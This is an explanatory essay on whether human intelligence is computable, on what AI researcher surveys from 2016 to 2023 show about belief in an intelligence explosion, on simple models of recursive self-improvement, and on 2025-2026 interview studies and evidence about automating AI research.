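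### Learning intelligence from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that even if a suitable program exists, finding it by machine learning is intractable. They grant that cognition is a form of computation but dispute the inference from "possible in principle" to "inevitable soon".

The thought experiment gives an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, advantages that no real engineer has. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations paired with human behavior, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The standard for success is also low. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviors are humanlike in a given situation, choosing at random succeeds 1% of the time, and her program only has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex.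 Her method can even fail to produce such a program most of the time.

The proof connects her task to an artificial puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already studied:

1. The puzzle supplies examples, each a string of bits with the label 0 or 1. It comes with a promise that either some small, efficient program labels every example correctly, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to work out which.
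2. From Hirahara's work it follows that no fast method can do this reliably, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that a large family of notoriously hard problems has no fast solution.
3. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for learning humanlike behavior. Give it the puzzle's examples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors.
4. Test whatever program it learns on new examples. If the program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. Otherwise none does.
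5. That would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible. So Dr. Ingenia has no fast method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that seem human in casual tests but fail careful ones. They argue that breaking the job into smaller pieces wouldn't help, because a fast way to learn the pieces and join them would also be a fast way to learn the whole.

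In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) replies that the proof goes wrong when it applies a method for learning human behavior to the puzzle's examples. Those examples can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, while human behavior is much more regular. A person's chess moves, for instance, nearly always obey the rules of chess. A method could use such regularities to learn human behavior quickly and still fail at the puzzle, so it could exist without contradiction.

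Guerzhoy also shows that the proof, if it worked, would apply to tasks machines can already learn. The mathematics doesn't refer to people, so one could replace "human behavior" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images, and conclude that learning to label them is intractable. Yet neural networks learned to label them well in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. These tasks are feasible because the data have structure and engineers choose methods that suit it.

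One possible defense of the proof is that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so their behavior includes arbitrary patterns. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited memory and write down their intermediate steps. Learning may become much easier if the training data include those steps, and without them the task may become artificial. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but that has no bearing on whether a machine can be as intelligent as the person.

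His objection seems to refute the published proof, but not its conclusion. He says he hasn't shown that learning human cognition is tractable. Someone could still prove that it's intractable using the actual structure of human behavior, but they would first have to describe that structure mathematically, which nobody has done.

### Limits above human level

Some results about uncomputability concern machines far more capable than people. In a survey of possible limits on self-improving AI, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarizes one such argument by the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann. Wiedermann ranks cognitive systems by the hardest kind of question they can answer, using a scale from logic called the arithmetical hierarchy.

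The halting problem is the problem of deciding whether *there is* a step at which a program stops. It is on the lowest uncomputable rung, Σ₁. Questions on the next rung, Σ₂, have the form "*there is* an x such that *for every* y, something checkable holds." An example is whether a program prints only finitely many numbers, meaning that *there is* a step after which *every* later step prints nothing. No algorithm answers all the questions on either rung, and the ladder has infinitely many rungs.

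Wiedermann places human-level intelligence at or below Σ₂. He argues that machines can't reach higher levels because they would need information that no computation can supply. This doesn't show that human intelligence is uncomputable, since a fully computable mind would also be below Σ₂. He expects future machines to solve the same problems people can, but much faster and more reliably.

It also isn't clear that Wiedermann has ruled out superintelligence. A machine that did a century of excellent physics in a week would greatly exceed human performance, even if people could eventually have answered all the same questions. His argument may rule out a mind that solves problems of a fundamentally higher kind, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require such a mind.

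The other result is that AIXI, the ideal agent described by the most fully developed mathematical theory of general intelligence, is uncomputable. Marcus Hutter built AIXI on Ray Solomonoff's earlier theory of prediction. If perfect intelligence is uncomputable, it may seem that intelligence itself must be too.

AIXI starts with no information about which world it is in, so it assigns a weight to every world that a program could generate, with more weight for simpler worlds. If the shortest program for a world is *K* bits long, the weight is proportional to 2^(−K), so a world with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. AIXI updates the weights after each observation by the ordinary rules of probability and takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also proposed an intelligence score that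 averages an agent's performance across all these worlds with the same kind of weighting. Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent can beat AIXI's score.

So AIXI is at the top of the scale, and every human and AI system falls below it. The top of a scale can be uncomputable even when the points below it are computable. For example, a program can run other programs for a million steps and report which ones have halted. It misses those that halt later, but raising the limit to a billion steps catches more of them. Each of these checkers is computable, and higher limits make them better, but a perfect checker can't exist. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues note that algorithms can approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computing power.

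If such algorithms can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, then for any score below the maximum, including a human's, some computable agent scores higher. This modestly supports computability, but only for people who accept the score as a measure of intelligence. The score averages performance over all computable worlds, most of them nothing like ours, so an agent could beat a person overall and still be worse at everything people care about. The simplest approximations also need rapidly growing computing power for steady gains, so they have little practical use.

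### Which objections justify a "no"?

Surveys have not yet asked whether some program, with unlimited time and memory, could match human intelligence. Several of these objections, even if correct, would not be a reason to answer no.

| Objection | What follows if it is right | Would it justify a "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose on physics | Brains use a process that no program can simulate | Yes, if intelligent behavior depends on that process |
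| Lucas and Penrose on Gödel | No program matches an ideal mathematician on every theorem | Yes for "every aspect" of intelligence, but doubtful for looser definitions |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Nobody can model a brain accurately enough | Only if no other kind of program would work |
| Searle | Running a program isn't enough for understanding | No, because performance could still match |
| van Rooij and colleagues | Learning humanlike behavior from data takes too long | No, because they grant that a program exists |
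| Wiedermann | Machines can't solve fundamentally harder kinds of problem than people can | No, because it concerns superintelligence |
| AIXI is uncomputable | No program is the best possible agent | No, because people aren't the best possible agent either |

The questions differed among the polls that allowed "never" as an answer, and some of these objections are better reasons for answering "never" than for denying that intelligence is computable. A reader convinced by van Rooij and colleagues could expect AGI never to arrive and still think that intelligence is computable. A fellow in Etzioni's poll who took superintelligence to mean solving a higher kind of problem could have answered "never" because he agreed with Wiedermann. Only respondents with views like those of Lucas, Penrose, or Landgrebe and Smith would be rejecting computability.

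## How likely do AI researchers think an intelligence explosion is?

AI researchers are split over whether automating research would set off an intelligence explosion, and the split hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. In three AI Impacts surveys over those years, about three in ten researchers thought the main argument for an explosion was likely to be right, about half thought it unlikely, and the rest put the odds at roughly even. This evidence is more direct than the evidence on computability because AI Impacts asked researchers about the argument itself, in the same words each time.

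### The question and the answers

AI Impacts asks respondents how likely it is that an argument made by "some people" is "broadly correct". The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

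At ten times the usual pace, one year brings as much new technology as ten years did before. Reaching that pace in five years requires it to rise by about 58% every year, so this is an explosion in the strict sense rather than a feedback loop that produces steady gains.

The respondents have recently published papers at leading AI conferences, and a random subset of them sees each question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 answers. AI Impacts posted the 2022 answers on its website, and the latest column comes from its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

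| How likely is the argument to be broadly correct? | May–June 2016 | June–August 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% | 23% |
| **People who answered this question** | 232 | 386 | 299 |
| **People who answered the survey** | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |

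*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the counts in the second-to-last row. The 2023 survey was by far the largest, but only about one in nine of its respondents answered this question, so the 9% who chose "quite likely" are about 27 people.

Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led the survey four times, most recently in 2024. Portfolio's account of the fourth round includes forecasts for HLMI and the risk of human extinction but no answers on the explosion argument, so the table stops at 2023.

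The share of respondents who thought the argument likely or quite likely was 29% in 2016, 33% in 2022 and 29% in 2023. With samples this small, chance can easily move such a share by five points, so the rise in 2022 may not reflect a change in opinion. "Quite likely" fell from 12% to 7% while "likely" rose from 17% to 26%, which is a bit more than chance would usually produce. Perhaps strong confidence in the argument became rarer after 2016. Using the middle of each answer's range (10%, 30% and so on), the average probability was about 43% in 2016, 45% in 2022 and 44% in 2023.

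Respondents disagreed a lot, which that average doesn't show. The distributions aren't far from an even split of 20% per answer, which is what random choice would produce. Fewer than a quarter of respondents ever chose "about even chance", the answer closest to the average.

### Do 53% think an explosion is at least 50% likely?

In 2023, 53% of the AI researchers surveyed chose one of the top three answers, meaning they thought an intelligence explosion was at least 41% likely. The share who thought it was at least 50% likely could be smaller, because the middle answer, "about even chance", also covers probabilities from 41% to 49%.

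The published answers only give a range for the share of respondents who thought the argument at least 50% likely to be correct. The share is 29% if everyone who chose the middle answer had 45% in mind, and 53% if they all had 55% in mind. For the 2016 results, the blog Slate Star Codex split the middle group in half and estimated that about 40% of researchers thought the argument more likely right than wrong. The same method gives 41% for 2023.

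Splitting the group evenly is only a guess. "About even chance" is a natural choice for someone who means exactly 50%. If all 24% meant that, then 53% thought the argument "at least 50% likely" to be correct but only 29% thought it "more likely than not", so a small change in wording would move the result by 24 points. AI Impacts avoided this problem by describing the equivalent figure for 2022, 54%, as the share who gave a probability above 40%.

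The 2016 answers show how far apart accurate summaries can be:

- 29% thought the argument likely to be correct (12% + 17%).
- 50% did not think it unlikely (12% + 17% + 21%).
- 50% thought it unlikely (24% + 26%).
- 71% did not think it likely (21% + 24% + 26%).

A writer can make researchers sound worried by quoting the second line or dismissive by quoting the fourth. Grace and colleagues write in a caption in their 2024 paper, in the style of the second line, that a majority since 2016 have chosen one of the top three answers. For 2016 that majority is very thin. The top three answers add up to 50% in the 2017 paper and 51% in figures that AI Impacts later recomputed, and one percentage point is about two of the 232 respondents.

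### What respondents were agreeing to

An argument that begins with "if" can be correct even when the "if" never comes true. A researcher might be 90% sure that automated research would lead to an explosion and still doubt that AI will do nearly all research and development this century. In 2016 many respondents did think this was a long way off. When AI Impacts asked some of them how likely it was that machines could do an AI researcher's job within 50 years, the median answer was 10%. Suppose one of those people also thought the explosion argument 70% likely to be correct. Her probability for that kind of explosion by 2066 should be at most about 10% × 70% = 7%. (Others had to name a year instead, and their median answer gave the job a 50% chance of being automatable in 50 years. The same sum would then come to 35%.)

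The word "could" also makes the answers hard to interpret. Two researchers might both think there is a 30% chance that automated research will make progress ten times faster. One might tick "unlikely" to report that 30%, while the other ticks "quite likely" because something with a 30% chance certainly *could* happen. A Slate Star Codex post raised the possibility that some respondents thought the argument was logically sound but didn't expect an explosion to happen.

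AI Impacts also asked about technology in general, whereas Good's argument was about intelligence. A researcher could expect an explosion in AI capabilities and still answer "unlikely", because drug trials, factories and power plants might keep technology as a whole from advancing ten times faster. Slate Star Codex overlooked this difference when it described its 40% as the share who expected AI to "explode" and suddenly become vastly more intelligent than people.

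AI Impacts also did not ask whether superintelligence needs an intelligence explosion. The answers are evidence about what would happen if research were automated, and they do not settle whether an explosion is necessary.

### Two years or thirty

Respondents seemed more skeptical when answering two related questions in the same surveys. Assuming HLMI exists, they estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. In all three rounds, the median was 20% for a speedup within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years. For machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", the median was 10% within two years in every round. Within thirty years, it was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022 and 2023.

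In 2017, Grace and colleagues cited the two-year answers when they wrote that researchers saw explosive progress after HLMI as "possible but improbable". Part of the gap between that description and the average of about 44% for the explosion argument comes from the time allowed, since the argument allows five years rather than two. A tenfold speedup over thirty years needs the pace of progress to rise by only 8% a year, while one over two years needs it to more than triple each year. If the 60 percentage points added between years 2 and 30 are spread evenly, the chance of a tenfold speedup within five years is about 26%, and it would be higher if more of the probability fell in the early years.

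The starting points also differ. HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task, including physical ones, and AI might do nearly all research before then. In that case, much of the speedup could come before HLMI, which would make a further tenfold increase in the two years afterward less likely.

Researchers disagreed about these questions too. In 2016 the middle half of the answers on a speedup within two years ranged from 5% to 50%, so at least a quarter of respondents put the chance at 50% or higher. For vastly superhuman machines within two years, the middle half ranged from 1% to 25%. Taking all three questions together, Grace and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the median participant did not expect an explosion but gave the idea "substantial credence", which seems a better summary than any single percentage.

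### Do their other forecasts fit?

Respondents also made forecasts that should be different if they expected an intelligence explosion. In 2016, some were asked how many years it would take for jobs to have a 50% chance of being automatable. The median answers, from AI Impacts, were 50 years for AI researchers' jobs and 90 years for all jobs, which leaves 40 years between automating AI research and automating everything else.

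An explosion should shrink that gap. If the pace of progress rises smoothly to ten times its old level over five years, those five years bring about 20 years' worth of ordinary progress. At the new pace, the other 20 years' worth takes two more years, so the gap closes in about seven. Slate Star Codex also described the long gap as a poor fit with a feedback loop. The typical respondent may not have expected an explosion, or may not have connected the two forecasts, which is quite plausible in a short survey. Automating some of the remaining jobs may also depend more on cheap robots than on clever research.

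Answers about the causes of past progress support the same conclusion. AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine that researchers had put half as much effort into AI over the previous decade. In 2022, the median answer was that there would have been 25% less progress. By that estimate, doubling the effort raised progress by a third, from 75% to 100% of what actually occurred. If every further doubling also raises progress by a third, a tenfold speedup takes eight doublings, or 256 times as much research effort. The 2016 median was 30% less progress, which implies about 90 times as much effort.

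Figures like these don't rule out an explosion. If a program can do research, companies can run as many copies of it as their computers allow, so 256 times the effort may be possible. The calculation also extrapolates very far from an answer about halving effort, and it holds hardware fixed. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood these questions in 2023, because surprisingly many answered that progress would have fallen by 0% or 100%. The figures show at most that the typical respondent didn't think progress rises in proportion to the number of researchers.

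### What has happened since each survey

The first round was a few months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the six years between the first and second rounds, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI released GPT-3. After the second round closed in August 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google released Bard, and Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude. Two open letters on AI safety also received wide publicity, and governments began to discuss regulating AI.

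Between the second and third rounds, the combined forecast for HLMI moved more than a decade earlier, while answers to the three questions on the explosion argument barely changed. Grace and colleagues call those answers "remarkably stable". The two results are compatible because ChatGPT gave researchers a reason to expect capable AI sooner, but much less evidence about what would happen once AI did nearly all the research.

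More direct evidence has appeared since October 2023. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that leading companies are now racing to build systems that can automate AI research. It also mentions a 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement at ICML, one of the two conferences whose authors AI Impacts has surveyed since 2016. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark among its authors. These people aren't a random sample, and they may take an explosion seriously without thinking it likely, but the subject has clearly moved closer to the center of the field. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 26.2% of the researchers said that AI capable of recursive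 self-improvement already exists and only 2.9% said it never will. Neither figure measures belief in an explosion, since a self-improving system may bring only steady gains.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, has asked them about a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI finishes years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Finishing a two-year project in two weeks would be about 52 times faster than normal, but technology as a whole could speed up by much less. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched reality, and that 28% would choose a slow one.

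The institute first presented the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, and later corrected the wording. An expert who expects 23% of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario may be almost certain that most will choose another, so her own probability for that scenario could be far below 23%. The scenario also combines several achievements, so the figure isn't a forecast of faster research alone.

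The panel's answers on a single hard research task were as scattered as the answers on the explosion argument. The institute asked in 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a small set of famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. (These are presumably the cutoffs for the top and bottom quarters, so some answers were even further apart.)

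## Why do researchers disagree about self-improving AI?

Researchers who disagree about an intelligence explosion mostly accept that AI can help build better AI. They argue about how much each improvement would speed up the next one, and small differences in the answer lead to very different forecasts. That may be one reason the ratings AI Impacts collected covered the whole scale.

### A model of the feedback loop

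Let A stand for the capability of the best AI, and suppose that AI does all the research that improves it. A simple model of the loop is

dA/dt = A^r

The left side is how fast capability is rising, and r is the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate relative to the current level, A^(r − 1). If r is 1, that rate stays constant and capability grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If r is below 1, the rate falls as capability rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, the rate rises and each doubling takes less time.

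If A starts at 1, its value at time t is (1 + 0.2t)^5 for r = 0.8, e^t for r = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5 for r = 1.2. The unit of time could be a year or a decade.

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

With r = 1.2, the first doubling takes about 0.65 units of time, and each later one takes 13% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into five units, so the formula diverges at t = 5.

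At t = 1, the differences between the three columns are small enough that noise in a benchmark might hide them. If one researcher thought r was 0.8 and another thought it was 1.2, nobody could yet use the data to show that either was wrong, even though their forecasts for t = 4 differ by a factor of more than 160.

No real system becomes infinitely capable. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow this kind of growth long before it diverges, so the curve becomes S-shaped. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1, because chips can run only so fast and researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. But if r stayed at 1.2 until A reached 3,000 and then dropped, an explosion would already have happened. Researchers disagree about whether r would ever be above 1, and for how long.

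Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that growth can't become infinite unless the time each round of self-improvement takes shrinks rapidly toward zero. If training always took three months, and successive generations multiplied capability by 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, capability would rise 120-fold in the first year and a further 3,024-fold in the second. That is faster than exponential, but still finite on every date. Ord says researchers have neglected this kind of growth. It would easily count as an explosion, so proving that AI progress can't reach infinity wouldn't rule one out.

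### What raises and lowers r

Progress in AI software depends on two opposing effects. Better software allows a company to run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, which speeds up research. It also uses up the easier ideas, which slows research down. Chan and colleagues represent these effects with two numbers, λ and β. Doubling the research workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while doubling the quality of the software divides it by 2^β because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If the workforce grows in proportion to software quality, the exponent in the model above is r = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. (Chan and colleagues use the letter r for the ratio λ/β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

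They take their figures from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on three subfields of AI, which gives an average λ of 1.40 and an average β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by about 2.6 because the workforce grows, and divides it by about 2 because new ideas get harder to find. Growth becomes 1.31 times as fast, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times faster than at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

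This calculation assumes full automation and no shortage of compute or data, and the estimates behind it are rough. The central estimates of the ratio λ/β in the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one to 0.73 and the other to 0.38. If the ratio were 0.73 and β were still 1.01, progress would slow, with each doubling taking about 21% longer than the last. The same nine doublings would then take about eight years.

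A λ of 1.40 also looks suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, but extra researchers often duplicate each other's work, so one would expect the pace to less than double. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew along with the workforce during the years these estimates cover, so it may have produced some of the progress credited to researchers. Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they treat a more capable AI as equivalent to more researchers, although no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one brilliant one.

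A shortage of compute could hold research back even if ideas stayed plentiful. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips for experiments and each experiment needs ten. It can run only 100 experiments at a time, no matter how many AI researchers it has. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply in a report for the research organization Forethought that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so software progress could keep accelerating even if the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

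Whether that reply works depends on how large the experiments have to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small ones, more efficient algorithms let them run more tests on the same chips. But they may have to test ideas at close to the scale of the biggest models. Then an algorithm that halves the computation an experiment needs also lets developers train a model twice as demanding, and the next experiments have to match that model's scale. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu in which this growth in experiment size would prevent a software explosion. Nobody knows yet whether experiments have to grow this way.

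A shortage of data could lower r too. Chan and colleagues say the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, companies get around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are correct. This partly works in AI research, since an AI can change a training method and measure the result. It works much less well in biology, because experiments still have to wait for cells to grow. Self-improving AI might therefore advance much faster in some subjects than in others.

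Some researchers think the usual models leave out feedback that would raise r. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson and three co-authors include feedback between several kinds of research. Better software might speed up chip design, for example, and better chips might speed up software research. They also include feedback from the economy, since a richer economy can pay for more research. Together these loops can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. But loops that run through factories and investment would take longer to complete than one that runs through software alone.

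### Walsh's objections and Yampolskiy's replies

Some objections to an explosion are older than these estimates. The AI researcher Toby Walsh presented six in his 2016 paper, *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He thought runaway growth might not happen, though he didn't deny that AI could surpass people. Yampolskiy went through all six in his 2017 reply, *The Singularity May Be Near*, although he had made much the same objections himself in 2015.

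Walsh's best-known point is that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence, so a dog that thought much faster would still not play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training. He also compares the dog to an old processor that is too slow to recognize live speech but could do it if it ran faster. The comparison is weak because the processor already has a program for recognizing speech, and the dog may have nothing equivalent for chess. Still, Walsh's point is a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion than it seems. An AI that already does research as well as a person can speed up progress without becoming cleverer, because running it ten times faster gets ten times as much research done, unless experiments slow it down.

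Walsh also argues that human intelligence is nothing special, so there is no reason to expect a tipping point when machines reach it. Yampolskiy replies that the Church–Turing thesis makes people equivalent to a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. That doesn't help much, because an ordinary laptop with enough memory can also run any program, and laptops don't redesign themselves. A better reply is that people currently do most of the difficult work in AI research, so a machine that matches them at it can take over that work, even if human intelligence is nothing special.

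Yampolskiy says the strongest objection may be that being good at a task is different from being good at improving your own ability to do it, which challenges Chalmers's proportionality thesis. He replies that a superintelligence would by definition beat people at AI research, so it would improve its successors if improvement were possible. But he concedes that this possibility is speculative. His reply also starts from a machine that is already superintelligent, whereas the dispute is about how AI would get from human level to superintelligence.

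Walsh says that, with diminishing returns, an AI might improve itself infinitely many times and still never pass some fixed level. Yampolskiy points out that shrinking gains can add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. But this series grows extremely slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20. An AI that improved like that would have no ceiling, but it would improve too slowly to cause an intelligence explosion.

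Walsh's last two objections concern physical limits and problems that no computer can solve. Yampolskiy replies that the physical limits may be too distant to matter, and that a machine can be superintelligent without solving such problems. Both replies seem right, though they only show that an explosion isn't impossible.

The philosopher David Thorstad is another prominent skeptic. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth, as in the r = 1.2 column, "a strong assumption". In the model, r has to stay above 1 through many doublings, while ideas run out and any task that AI can't yet do takes up a growing share of the time. Evidence that r is above 1 today would therefore be only part of the case for an explosion. Nobody has observed r at the capability levels that matter, so researchers who expect an explosion have to extrapolate, and skeptics like Thorstad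 can reasonably ask why the trend would continue.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Surveys can show how many researchers doubt an explosion but not why. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people about their reasons in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier AI companies (defined in the study as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

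| What participants said | Number out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 |
| AI will progress from helping with code to doing research by itself | 17 |
| Technical limits make explosive growth doubtful | 16 |
| Having research ideas is a different skill from carrying them out | 15 |
| Compute could be a limit | 11 |
| Data could be a limit | 5 |
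| AI can't achieve recursive self-improvement | 2 |

Since 20 people ranked automated research among the worst risks and 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth, at least 11 must have done both. These views are consistent because steady but fast progress could cause the problems participants described, even without an explosion. In 18 interviews, participants said automated research would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 they worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

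How strong the feedback would be depends heavily on whether AI can choose research ideas as well as carry them out. Suppose carrying out experiments takes 80% of a researcher's time and deciding which to run takes 20%. If AI did the experimental work instantly, research would go five times faster, but it would get no faster until AI also learned to choose experiments. Many participants thought AI lacked creativity. Two of them thought coming up with ideas was easy and telling good ones from bad was hard. A PhD student said this might stay difficult because most ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot the valuable ones in advance. The student also thought models tend to learn what is typical of their data rather than what is exceptional.

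A research scientist at a frontier company agreed that judgment was the key but was more optimistic about it. The scientist thought self-improvement would take off once models could reliably evaluate their own answers, because "human time" would then no longer limit research. The two disagreed mainly about how soon machines would learn to judge research, which is a much narrower question than whether an explosion is possible.

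Participants may also have understood "intelligence explosion" differently. When the term first came up, the interviewers defined it as a loop leading to "exponential growth in AI capabilities" that eventually needs no people. In the model above, exponential growth is the r = 1 case, in which the growth rate never rises. But the interviewers also said in their definition that each generation would arrive faster than the last, and the wording they prepared for a later question included "explosive growth" beyond human comprehension. A participant could accept one description and doubt another.

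The sample can't show how common each view is among researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about 14% took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional networks and recommendations from earlier participants. People who write about self-improvement probably take it more seriously than most other researchers do. Field and colleagues tried to offset this by including known critics and asking participants to suggest people who disagreed with them.

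Some of the counts are also uncertain. One author worked out the themes alone, so no second reader could catch misjudgments. For the charts of participants' positions, including how serious they thought the risk was, the team had Anthropic's AI model Claude classify the transcripts one at a time, with "unsure" as an option. Field and colleagues write in one place that two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement and in another that all but one accepted that it was possible. The difference is only one person, but it suggests that the figures are approximate.

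Two smaller interview studies came first. According to Field and colleagues, David Owen studied how the self-improvement loop would start, interviewing eight researchers about the different tasks in AI research and when AI would be able to do them. Jared Leibowich and colleagues studied how strong the loop would then be. They asked five researchers to imagine that AI research was already fully automated and to say what would speed up and what would get in the way. Field and colleagues covered both topics but concentrated on risks and what to do about them. The three studies together included at most 38 people, so they are better for understanding the arguments than for counting supporters.

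### Companies and universities

The clearest split in the interviews was between frontier companies and universities. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through small improvements. Academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs, and they were more skeptical about explosive growth. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company scientist objected to the idea that somebody would suddenly get self-improvement working, because the change already seemed gradual.

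Participants offered several explanations for the split. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen how fast AI was improving and had watched earlier arguments against further progress turn out to be false. Academics tended to remember decades of large promises that the field often failed to keep. Both groups were judging by how past predictions had turned out, but they drew on different periods, so each could believe that the record supported its view.

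Other explanations have less to do with evidence. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier company, and these companies have to impress investors, while academics have to impress reviewers. One PhD student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics might fear losing funding. Participants said that managers at the companies encouraged such discussions.

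Company researchers may be more confident because they know more, in which case outsiders should move toward their view. Outsiders have less reason to do so if the confidence comes from companies attracting believers. The interviews can't separate these explanations, and both are probably partly true. The split may also be partly geographic, though the evidence for this is impressions from very few people. A professor from China said people there thought an explosion was impossible or years away and that Chinese companies cared more about applications. Several participants with European experience described similar skepticism.

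### Evidence from 2026

The interviewees mostly agreed that AI would master coding first, and later events have supported them. Chan and colleagues report that the AI-written share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They also say AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed. One industry researcher had told Field and colleagues that progress at evaluating ideas might make an explosion seem closer if it carried over to new subjects. But according to the same paper, GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete.

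Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026, writing in a personal capacity according to Stan (2026) in *The Window for Action May Close*. They come from both companies and universities, so the split between the two is far from absolute. They think that automated research could cause an intelligence explosion and that governments should prepare for one, but they describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

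They estimate that a single company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. By their estimate, OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction. This assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and that the company would use all of its computing power for running models on this work, including what now serves customers. It also leaves out the chips the researchers would need for experiments.

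Anthropic measured the share of its own research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision, and found that it rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. This 26-fold increase in automation doesn't make research 26 times as fast. If the automated work would otherwise have taken 26% of researchers' time and now takes none of it, they can finish a project about 1.35 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, doubling the pace would require AI to take over work that fills 50% of researchers' time, and a tenfold speedup would require 90%.

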